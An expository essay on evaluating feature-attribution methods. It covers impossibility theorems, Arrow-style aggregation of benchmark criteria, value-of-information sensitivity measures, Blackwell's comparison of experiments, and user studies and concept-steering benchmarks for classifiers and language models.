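The no-free-lunch theorem guarantees a failure somewhere, possibly far from the input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some methods can fail right next to it. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the output minus the average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

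$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

A method is *linear* if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

A model with one feature shows the difficulty. Let the input be $x = 2$ and the baseline 0, and compare three models:

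| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | If $x$ rises slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | The output rises |
| $\min(x, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | The output stays the same |
| $\min(x, 3 - x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | The output falls |

Completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in every case. If $x$ is an applicant's savings and the output is a credit score, the applicant can't tell from the attribution whether saving more would help. The attribution can also change when the model stays the same near the applicant. If someone changes the model $x/2$ only below $x = 1$, so that its output at 0 becomes −4, the attribution rises from 1 to 5.

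Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model has both. One can construct such a model by keeping the behaviour near the input fixed and changing the model farther away until the average over the baseline gives the desired value. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the changed model can depend on just one of them.

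The proof assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain the bent ones. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't.

Now suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two local behaviours, such as rising and falling. The specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and the sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it when the second is true. If both are worst cases over all the possible models, then

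$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets exactly 1.

The theorem shows that completeness and linearity don't guarantee that a method is reliable for questions about local behaviour. SHAP satisfies both properties, and the theorem doesn't imply that its values are random or uninformative about the models people actually train. Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

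The problem can also be common. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models such as $ax^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, the attribution is $0.25a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time. Someone who ignored the attribution and always guessed a negative slope would be wrong equally often.

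The evidence for trained models is experimental. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether its attribution predicted both the direction of the effect and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

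Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient, where it exists, always detects whether a model's output is sensitive to a small enough change in the input, while complete and linear methods have no such guarantee. The theorem therefore supports ranking the gradient above those methods for this task. The advantage disappears for larger changes. For example, the model $\min(x, 3 - x)$ has a slope of 1 at $x = 1.4$, but raising $x$ by 1 lowers the output from 1.4 to 0.6.

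Bilodeau and colleagues get around the impossibility results by defining the task first and then querying the model directly. Suppose the question is whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01, and the output never changes faster than the feature does. A change that large must build up over at least a fifth of the interval, and the output differs from its starting value throughout that stretch. The chance that eleven random points all miss that stretch is below 10%. The number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 model runs detect such a change more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. An exact SHAP calculation with one baseline and ten features takes only 1,024 runs, but it doesn't answer this question.

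Gajewski and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason for their local method, VARSHAP. Its attributions add up to the output's local variance instead of its difference from a baseline, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But the models $x$ and $-x$ get the same VARSHAP attribution, because negating a model doesn't change its variance. The method can show that savings matter near this applicant, but not whether the applicant should save more.

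Another impossibility theorem, from *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), concerns rankings of features rather than methods. It applies to strongly correlated features, such as income and debts in the bank's model. Training the model twice can produce two equally good versions, one relying more on income and the other more on debts. A ranking that is faithful to each version therefore can't stay the same when the model is retrained. The paper's solution is to average SHAP values over many trained models and report a tie between the two features. The theorem doesn't rule out ranking SHAP against other methods.

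### Criteria as voters

Even when each criterion ranks the methods clearly, someone has to combine the rankings. Suppose three criteria rank methods A, B and C as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | A | B | C |
| Stability | B | C | A |
| Cost | C | A | B |

If each criterion has one vote, A beats B on faithfulness and cost, B beats C on faithfulness and stability, and C beats A on stability and cost, each by two votes to one. These results form a cycle, so any ranking of the three methods would overrule at least one majority.

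The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. With at least three methods and two criteria, no rule can turn every possible combination of rankings into an overall ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If every criterion puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each criterion orders A and B.
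- No single criterion always decides the result.

A special case shows why. Suppose a rule for three criteria treats the criteria alike and the methods alike. In the cycle, A leads B, B leads C and C leads A, always by two to one, so the rule must give the same verdict in all three comparisons. If that verdict favours either side, the result is a cycle, so the rule must call every two-to-one split a tie. Now suppose the criteria produce the orders CAB, ABC and ACB. They split two to one between A and C, and also between B and C, so both pairs tie. A ranking would then have to tie A with B, even though all three criteria put A above B. Arrow's theorem extends this to rules that give criteria unequal influence.

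Benchmark designers often avoid cycles by adding up or averaging ranks, which breaks the condition that only A and B should affect the order of A and B. Suppose a fourth method, D, is last on faithfulness and cost, and third on stability, just ahead of A. The table gives the sum of each method's ranks, where lower is better:

| Methods compared | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 5 | | |
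| A, B and C | 6 | 6 | 6 | |
| A, B, C and D | 7 | 6 | 6 | 11 |

A starts ahead of B, ties with it once C enters, and falls behind once D enters. Nothing about A or B has changed, and D is worse than both B and C on every criterion. A developer who wanted B to rank above A could add D to the comparison.

### How often cycles and flips occur

Arrow's theorem guarantees that at least one combination of rankings will cause problems, but a given benchmark may never produce it. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) checked how often such combinations occur in HELM MMLU, a benchmark that gives language models exam questions in 57 subjects and records several metrics for each. They treated each metric as a voter that ranks the models. On formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 the fastest and GPT-3.5 the briefest. A majority of the metrics ranked GPT-4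 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4.

Cycles appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects, but this result is less decisive than it sounds. A subject counted if any three of six metrics produced a cycle among any three of 22 models, so each subject had about 30,000 chances to count. A separate test used 83 sets of three to nine models and 42 sets of metrics. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The 94% overstates the consistency, because four of the six metrics in that test were versions of accuracy. When the only metrics were accuracy, speed and length, 81% of the rankings were consistent.

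Flips were also common. For each subject, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models by average rank on the same three metrics, then added one more model. This flipped the order of at least one of the original pairs in 44 of the 57 subjects. In world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all the others, dropped Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it worsened Claude's rank on speed but not GPT-3.5's.

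### When majorities agree

Gordienko and colleagues also examine three patterns of rankings that rule out cycles. Rankings are *single-peaked* if the candidates can be placed along a line so that each criterion ranks one candidate highest and the others lower the farther they are from it on either side. Explanation methods might fit on a line from quick and crude to slow and thorough. Speed would favour one end and faithfulness the other, while stability might favour something in between. Of any three methods on such a line, no criterion ranks the middle one last. In the cycle above, each method is ranked last once, so no such line exists.

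Rankings are *group-separable* if every set of three or more candidates contains a smaller group that each criterion places entirely above or entirely below the rest of the set. Some criteria can place the group above while others place it below. If the number of criteria is odd and no criterion has ties, either pattern guarantees that majority voting gives a consistent ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions. The third pattern is near-consensus, in which any two criteria disagree about at most one pair of candidates.

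All three patterns are sufficient but not necessary. Gordienko and colleagues compared language models on accuracy, speed and length. They also compared ordinary classifiers on two other benchmarks, using accuracy and two robustness metrics for PMLB, and accuracy, training time and prediction time for OpenML.

| Benchmark | At least one pattern holds | Majority ranking is consistent | One candidate beats every other |
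|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | 5% | 50% | 76% |

The last column includes the cases with a consistent ranking. A benchmark can therefore often show which method is best even when it can't rank the rest.

All this evidence concerns language models and classifiers. No published study seems to have tested explanation methods for majority cycles or order flips. The trade-off between faithfulness and compute resembles the one between accuracy and speed, so OpenML may be the closest comparison, but that is a guess.

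As a small test, majority voting can be applied to the average ranks that Gajewski and colleagues reported for eight versions of VARSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME. If faithfulness with random replacement values, robustness and complexity each count as one vote, the result ranks all eight versions without a cycle. The three VARSHAP versions come first, then the two KernelSHAP versions, then the three LIME versions. Measuring faithfulness with black replacement values instead also produces no cycle and keeps the families in the same order, although the best VARSHAP setting changes from $\sigma = 1.0$ to $\sigma = 0.6$.

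Both sets of rankings are group-separable. The three LIME versions rank at the top under black replacement values and at the bottom under the other criteria, but they are always next to each other. The number of criteria must be odd here too. If both faithfulness measures are counted, VARSHAP with $\sigma = 1.0$ ties with the versions at 0.6 and 0.3, yet 0.6 beats 0.3, so no ranking fits all three results. This is weak evidence about explanation methods in general, because versions of one method are likely to rank together and each criterion is already an average of several scores, some of which conflict.

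Larger benchmarks could repeat the test with more varied methods. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on 17 scores, using models that read the text, layout and images of documents. Only a few methods did consistently well, and occlusion was the most faithful and interpretable overall. Several faithfulness and complexity scores agreed moderately or strongly with each other, which should make cycles among those scores less likely.

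They also found two scores unreliable, one of them a noisy version of infidelity. Unreliable scores can cause conflicts that look like a problem of aggregation. In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026), two ways of combining metrics ranked four language models differently until the researchers removed metrics that couldn't properly distinguish the models. There were no majority cycles, though that may only reflect the small number of models and one clear winner. A benchmark designer should check that every metric measures something before attributing a conflict to Arrow's theorem.

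### Ways around Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only the order of the methods on each criterion, and numerical scores contain more information than that order. *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (2021) cites a 1976 proof by Keeney that averaging numerical ratings meets all of Arrow's requirements. Each method's average depends only on its own ratings, so adding a new method can't change the order of two existing ones.

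This works only if the ratings share a fixed scale, and faithfulness and running time have no natural common unit. Klein and colleagues say that averaging normalised scores is current practice in explainability, and warn that it hides disagreement between the scores and can go wrong when a score has no upper limit. Normalising can also let a third method change the order of two others again. Suppose A has a faithfulness of 0.8 and takes 30 seconds, B has 0.6 and takes 10 seconds, and C has 0.4 and takes 20 seconds. If the worst method on each criterion gets 0 and the best gets 1, the totals are 1 for A, 1.5 for B and 0.5 for C. Now add D, which has a faithfulness of 0.4 and takes 110 seconds. The normalised running times of A, B and C become 0.8, 1 and 0.9, so their totals become 1.8, 1.5 and 0.9, and A now ranks above B.

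To prevent this, the designer has to fix the scale in advance, for example by deciding that ten seconds are worth 0.1 of faithfulness. That is a judgement about what users need, and users will differ on it. Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, weight complexity, faithfulness and stability to merge several explanations into one. They found that weighted sums worked best, along with TOPSIS, a technique that prefers options close to an ideal one. But a result like this can't show that the weights are right.

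Majority voting can also use weights, with extra votes for a more important criterion. If faithfulness gets three votes and stability and cost get one each, the cycle disappears and the order is A, B, C. But the other two criteria can then never outvote faithfulness, which makes it a dictator, and Arrow's conditions exclude dictators. This may not matter to a user who only needs stability and cost to be acceptable.

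If no justified weights are available and the majority ranking isn't consistent, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a method that beats every other. If there is none, they recommend the smallest group in which every member beats every method outside the group. In the example with four methods, A, B and C each beat D by a majority, so they form the shortlist. On OpenML, 19 of the 80 datasets had no winner, and this procedure shortened the list for 18 of them.

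The most cautious option is to rank one method above another only when it dominates. Rodemann and Blocher take a similar approach when they accept partial rankings of optimizers. Dominance never produces a cycle, and adding a method can't change how two others are ranked. But it doesn't meet Arrow's requirement of a complete ranking. It ranks D below B and C, but not against A, because D is more stable than A. It also leaves A, B and C unranked against each other. The ranking can become less informative as designers add criteria, since a method that was worse on three scores may be better on a fourth.

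## Can methods be compared by the decisions and tasks they serve?

It is hard to say in general how much extra running time a gain in faithfulness justifies, but people facing a particular decision can ask how much better they would choose if they had a given piece of information. Decision theorists call this expected gain the value of information. Sensitivity analysts use it to rank features. Researchers who test explanation methods on real tasks measure something similar, usually without calculating it formally.

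### The value of learning a feature

Suppose a company can accept a project that pays $0.6 + X_1 + X_2$ million euros, or decline it and get nothing. $X_1$ is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. $X_2$ is −2 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 2/19, or about 0.105. Both features average zero, so the project pays 0.6 million euros on average and the company should accept it.

$X_1$ has a variance of 0.25 and $X_2$ has a variance of 0.21, so $X_1$ ranks first by Sobol' indices, which are shares of the output's variance. But learning $X_1$ is worth nothing, because the expected payment is 1.1 if $X_1$ is high and 0.1 if it is low, and the company should accept in both cases. If the company learns that $X_2$ is −2, the expected payment is −1.4, and declining avoids that loss. This happens 5% of the time, so learning $X_2$ is worth 0.05 × 1.4 = 0.07, or 70,000 euros. The company shouldn't pay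 more than that for even a perfect study of $X_2$.

In general, if $u(X, a)$ is the payoff of choice $a$, the value of learning $X_i$ is

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(X,a) \mid X_i]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(X,a)]$$

The first term is the expected payoff of choosing after learning $X_i$, and the second is the expected payoff of choosing without it.

The fixed payment of 0.6 has no effect on any variance or slope, yet changing it can reverse the ranking:

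| Fixed payment | Value of learning $X_1$ | Value of learning $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.4, learning $X_1$ would change the decision half the time but save only 0.1 each time, while learning $X_2$ would change it 5% of the time and save 1.6 each time. *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Felli and Hazen, 1998) proposed the value of information as a sensitivity measure for medical decisions because the existing measures considered only how likely a decision was to change. Those measures would rank $X_1$ first here.

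The value of learning one feature can also depend on what else the company learns. If the project paid 0.6 plus the values of two independent features, each equally likely to be +0.5 or −0.5, learning either one alone would be worth nothing, so an analyst who screened the features one at a time would discard both. But learning both would be worth 0.1, because the company could avoid the 0.4 loss that occurs a quarter of the time, when both are low.

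Engineers face a similar choice when deciding whether to replace a structure. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou, 2021) gives an example in which failure costs 100 million and replacement costs 1 million, so replacement is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 1%. The current estimate is 0.74%, so the best choice is to do nothing. Learning the structure's strength helps only if it raises the estimate above 1%. If the estimate rose to 3%, replacing the structure would save an expected 2 million.

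*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* describes a choice between three Swiss sites for storing nuclear waste. One criterion is the probability that erosion exposes the waste within a million years. A geological factor might strongly affect this probability without changing which site is best, while a factor with a smaller effect might change the choice. In that case, geologists should study the second factor first, although a variance-based ranking would put it lower.

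### Familiar measures as values of information

An analyst often doesn't know which decisions a model will serve. When this happens, *Value of Information, Scoring Rules and Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis* (Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues, 2018) treats the forecast itself as the decision. The analyst reports something about the output, and a scoring rule penalises the report once the true value is known. A feature's importance is how much the expected score would improve if the analyst could learn the feature's value before reporting.

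If the penalty is the squared error, the analyst's best report is the mean of $Y$, and the expected penalty is the variance of $Y$. After the analyst learns $X_i$, the expected penalty is the average variance that remains. Learning $X_i$ therefore reduces the expected penalty by $V(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i])$, the numerator of the first-order Sobol' index. The numerator of the total index is the reduction from learning $X_i$ last, when the analyst already knows every other feature.

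Other measures correspond to other reports and penalties. Mutual information is the value of learning a feature when the analyst reports a full probability density and the score is the logarithm of that density at the true value. Borgonovo and colleagues also derive the measure for the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). This score adds up, over every possible level, the squared difference between the reported probability that the output is below that level and what happened (1 if it was below, 0 if not).

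In one example, the output is the time until a critical event, and two uncertain features add to the event's rate. The variance-based measure is 19% higher for $X_2$ than for $X_1$. Under the CRPS, the value of learning $X_2$ is 88.5% of the value of learning $X_1$, so the order reverses. If analysts expect their reports to be scored in these ways, they should use the first ranking when reporting the mean and the second when reporting the whole distribution.

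This approach gives analysts a reason to prefer some measures to others. Borgonovo and colleagues advise against measures that aren't the value of information under any scoring rule. One popular measure is the average area between the output's densities before and after learning a feature's value. They know of no scoring rule that yields this measure and suspect that none exists, though this is difficult to prove. They do show that it is the value of information for a more artificial payoff that depends on the model. The published version, *Probabilistic sensitivity measures as information value* (2021), gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a measure to qualify.

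Choosing what to report doesn't always settle the ranking. Fissler and Pesenti (2022), in *Sensitivity Measures Based on Scoring Functions*, point out that many penalties can share the same best report and still rank features differently. For the project, take the penalty

$$e^{-y} - e^{-a}(1 + a - y)$$

where $a$ is the reported payment and $y$ is the true one. The best report is still the mean, but overestimating is worse than underestimating. With a report of 0.6, a payment 2 lower than expected costs 2.4 and a payment 2 higher costs 0.6. Learning $X_1$ is now worth 0.070 and learning $X_2$ is worth 0.123, whereas squared error gives 0.25 and 0.21.

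Fissler and Pesenti recommend penalties that don't depend on the output's units, along with Murphy diagrams, which plot the results for a family of simple penalties. When the report is the mean, each simple penalty is equivalent to an accept-or-decline choice with a different threshold, much like the rows of the table above. If one feature were worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it would rank at least as high under every penalty that makes the mean the best report. In the project, the ranking of the two features reverses at a fixed payment of 1/3, so neither meets this condition.

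### Better for every decision

Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) gives a strict test for whether one source of information is better than another for every decision. It calls one experiment more informative than a second if a decision-maker can achieve with the first anything achievable with the second, for every possible set of choices and losses. Blackwell credits this definition to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He showed that the first experiment is more informative if someone who doesn't know the truth can reproduce the second's results by adding noise to the first's. He proved the converse for two possible states of the world in 1951, and the general theorem followed in 1953.

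For example, suppose one medical test is right 90% of the time for both ill and healthy patients, and another is right 80% of the time. A doctor with the first test can imitate the second by reversing one result in eight at random, since 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. The first test is therefore at least as good for every decision. Now suppose one test detects every ill patient but gives false alarms for half of healthy patients, and another never gives false alarms but misses half of ill patients. A doctor with only one of these tests can't use it to imitate the other. The first is better for ruling out the illness and the second for confirming it.

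Blackwell's criterion also applies to explanations if the unknown state is the model and the explanation is what the user sees before making a decision about it. Exact Sobol' indices and DGSMs (average squared slopes) contain no random error. The DGSMs are therefore more informative than the indices only if any two models with the same DGSMs also have the same indices. The reverse comparison works the same way. Two pairs of models, with independent features uniform between 0 and 1, show that both conditions fail:

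| Model | Sobol' indices | DGSMs |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 |
| $2x$ | 1 | 4 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 and 1 |
| $x_1 + 0.225\sin(2\pi x_2)$ | 0.77 and 0.23 | 1 and 1 |

(The factor 0.225 is a rounded value of $\sqrt2/(2\pi)$, which makes the DGSMs exactly equal. None of these models has interactions, so the first-order and total indices are the same.)

Suppose an engineer measures $x$ with an error of 0.01 and can tolerate an error of 0.015 in the output. The measurement is accurate enough for the first model but not for the second, and the engineer can tell which model it is from the DGSMs but not from the indices. For the other pair, suppose an analyst wants to fix $x_2$ at its midpoint and can tolerate an average squared error of 0.05. The error would be 0.083 for $x_1 + x_2$ and 0.025 for the model with the wave, and only the indices would let the analyst distinguish the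 two.

Variances and DGSMs are also incomparable, although reporting variances instead of shares would distinguish the first pair, which differs only in scale. For example, $x$ and $0.408\sin(2\pi x)$ both have a variance of 1/12, but their DGSMs are 1 and 3.29. Reporting both variances and DGSMs is at least as informative as reporting either one.

Blackwell's criterion does rank some methods. If two estimators of the same quantity have normally distributed errors with mean zero and known variances, the less accurate one is equivalent to the more accurate one with added noise. The more accurate estimator is then better for every decision based on that quantity, as with the two thermometers.

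The criterion also ranks a complete list of a neural network's parameters above any explanation computed from them, since anyone with the parameters could compute the explanation. That ranking is correct for a user with unlimited time and ability, but a loan officer would learn nothing from a billion numbers. So it takes experiments to find out which explanations help people.

### Teaching people to predict a classifier

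Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether explanations teach people to predict what an image classifier will do. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks, roughly 30 per explanation method or comparison group. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and an explanation of each, then predicted its output for seven new images without explanations. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of people who had trained without explanations, and combined the three sessions into a utility score, where 1 means the explanations made no difference.

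The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this bias. The second distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when it would fail.

The methods included Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the activity in a late layer of the network. As a control, one group saw a map of visually striking regions that didn't depend on the classifier. Bold marks the methods that did significantly better than no explanation.

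| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for finding the background bias. It raised average accuracy from 62% to 82%, while the gradient raised it to only 66%. For the leaves, the gradient tied for first place and Grad-CAM was no longer significantly better than no explanation. Grad-CAM's large advantage disappeared, but there is only weak evidence that the order reversed, because the two methods' accuracies differed by only about two percentage points, roughly the sampling error expected with 30 people per group. No method helped significantly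 with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method overall because it helped in the only two tasks where explanations helped. In both, SmoothGrad scored at least as well as the gradient, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. It did better than Grad-CAM and occlusion on the leaf task but worse on the husky task, so the scores only partially rank the methods.

The control map led to slightly worse predictions than no explanation in two of the tasks. An ideal decision-maker could ignore a useless map, so for them the value of information can't be negative. Such a map may mislead real people, though the differences here are small.

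### Faithfulness as a predictor of usefulness

Colin and colleagues then checked whether a deletion score, a common measure of faithfulness, predicted how useful the methods were. The score didn't explain why the methods failed on the foxes. In the other two tasks, the least useful methods scored among the best on deletion. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the correlation as negative in those two tasks and says it varies by task. With only six methods per task, the negative correlations could be due to chance. A deletion ranking also depends on the baseline, so another faithfulness score might have predicted usefulness better. Still, developers who relied on this deletion score would have picked a poor method for these participants.

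The team considered two other reasons for the failure on the foxes. One was that complicated heatmaps might be harder to learn from. The team estimated complexity by how well each map compressed as an image file. Simpler maps were more useful for the huskies, but complexity didn't explain the results for the foxes.

Visual similarity between the highlighted regions of the two classes predicted utility better. Greater similarity correlated strongly with lower utility across the methods and tasks. A heatmap can show that the classifier uses a fox's ears without showing whether it responds to their width or their pointed tips. When both species have similar ears, a participant learns little from knowing that the classifier uses them. The evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests, because there were only three tasks and they differed in many other ways, including the networks and what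 participants already knew about the animals.

In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) concludes that attribution methods are good enough to find biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. He therefore turned to methods that also describe what the network detects in a region. The fox experiment justifies this research direction, but it used only one pair of species, so it can't show that attribution fails on all difficult images.

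### Detecting and steering concepts in language models

Tests on language models show a similar dependence on the task. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to concepts, such as baseball. If they find the right pattern, they may be able to use it to detect when a text is about baseball, or strengthen it to make the model bring baseball into its answers.

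*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored methods separately on these two tasks, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in each of two versions of the language model Gemma 2. The detection score is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a text with the concept than to one without it, so random guessing gets 0.5. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The answer's overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

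The main methods were:

- Difference in means subtracts the average internal numbers for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.
- A linear probe learns the weighted sum of the internal numbers that best separates the two groups.
- ReFT-r1, the team's own method, trains one direction for both tasks.
- A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to rebuild the internal numbers from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time.
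- Prompting simply asks a language model whether the concept is present, or tells it to include the concept.

Researchers call the autoencoder's patterns features too, although they are inside the model rather than among its inputs.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
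| Sparse autoencoder, patterns chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The first three methods don't differ significantly on detection, but their steering scores range from 0.10 to 0.54. Choosing the autoencoder's patterns with labelled examples greatly improved detection and slightly worsened steering. The rank correlation between detection and steering scores is only 0.33 across the nine methods used for both tasks.

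The noise example from earlier suggests one reason for the gap. To recover a signal from $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = n$, the best weights are 1 and −1. But a stronger signal raises $x_1$ and doesn't change $x_2$, so someone who tried to imitate it by following the weights would wrongly lower $x_2$ as well. Difference in means would find the right direction, because it compares the average measurements when the signal is high with those when it is low. A linear probe in a language model could have the same problem, although AxBench didn't test this explanation.

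Some methods can still be ranked across the two tasks. Difference in means beat the linear probe and the ordinary sparse autoencoder on both average scores. Prompting and ReFT-r1 can't be ranked this way because each did better on one task, although the difference in detection is small. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.43 on detection, below random guessing. But that test used its attributions for a separate classifier as concept scores, which is a very different task from dividing up the change in one prediction.

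Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly overturned the poor result for sparse autoencoders. They still used a sparse autoencoder but changed how they chose and named its patterns. AxBench had used descriptions written by a language model, and Wu and colleagues acknowledged that shallow descriptions were partly to blame for the low scores. Jørgensen and Hansen matched patterns to the tags that people had put on posts in 11 online forums, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these patterns came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a way of retraining a model by adding a small number of weights, but prompting still did better.

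The comparison with LoRA isn't entirely fair, because LoRA's score came from AxBench's original concepts. The new concepts were the ones the autoencoder captured best, and many had simpler names. Prompting also scored higher on them. But the autoencoder almost closed its gap to prompting in the ratings for including the concept, and simpler names don't fully explain that gain. Jørgensen and Hansen also found answers that clearly matched a concept but got zero from the judging model. The autoencoder's original AxBench score therefore also reflected the descriptions and the judge.

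Which of these scores matters depends on the user. Someone who only wants the model to talk about baseball should use a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with an autoencoder a form of controlled damage to the model, so they don't recommend it for ordinary products. Researchers, however, can use successful steering as evidence that they have named a pattern correctly.

### SHAP on the patterns of a sparse autoencoder

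In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Samuel Xie and Noura Al-Moubayed tested whether attribution methods could identify which autoencoder patterns affect a language model's output. They used GPT-2 Small, a small, early language model, with an autoencoder of 32,768 patterns. They trained a probe to predict from these patterns whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP and other methods to explain the probe.

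They then strengthened each of 116 patterns in turn and recorded how much the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. An attribution could be right about the size of this effect, its direction, or both. These are the rank correlations for a linear probe:

| Attribution | With the size of the effect | With its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
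| Probe weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Only the correlations of 0.26 and 0.41 were statistically significant. SHAP was therefore the better guide to which patterns had large effects, while the probe's weights better predicted whether a pattern made the model's output more positive or more negative. Neither correlation is high enough to choose individual patterns with confidence.

SHAP may have failed on direction because its values were averaged over many sentences. For a linear probe, a pattern's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from its average. Over many sentences, the positive and negative distances largely cancel, so the sign of the averaged value depends mostly on chance. SHAP values for single sentences contained some information about direction. Among the patterns active in a sentence, their correlation with the signed effect was 0.14, compared with −0.31 for the averaged values.

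When the probe was a small neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but correlations of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the effects. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that they identify what controls the language model.

The SHAP values for the linear probe were exact, so the low correlations don't show that SHAP explained the probe incorrectly. The experiment tested whether an explanation of the probe also predicts what controls the language model, and the probe and the model can depend on different patterns. The outcome measure was also imperfect. When the researchers edited sentences to add or remove sentiment, the preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved in the expected direction only 70% to 77% of the time. A better measure of sentiment might produce higher correlations.

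In another test with edited sentences, the attribution methods were much better at identifying the patterns that changed when the researchers added a positive or negative clause (a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is random guessing) than when they deleted an emotional word (0.52). These methods could therefore help a developer more with finding the cause of an unwanted phrase than with finding out why an expected phrase is missing.

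### How far task results carry over

A ranking of methods based on one task may hold only for that task. Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points for the huskies and 7 for the leaves, but people who used it for the foxes did 6 points worse than people without explanations. An analyst who had seen only the husky result would have greatly overestimated how much the method would help with the other two tasks.

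Some results carry over between models and layers. In AxBench, prompting steered better than difference in means, which steered better than the sparse autoencoder, in both layers of both models. Changing the model's size or the layer had less effect on the order of these three methods than switching from steering to detection. However, both models belong to the same family, and Jørgensen and Hansen's results show that the choice of concepts can make a large difference even when the task stays the same.

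Faithfulness benchmarks also test methods on one specific task. A deletion score, for example, measures how well a method finds the features whose replacement by a particular baseline lowers the model's output. Users with a different task have to assume that the ranking carries over, and Colin and colleagues' results give little support for that assumption.

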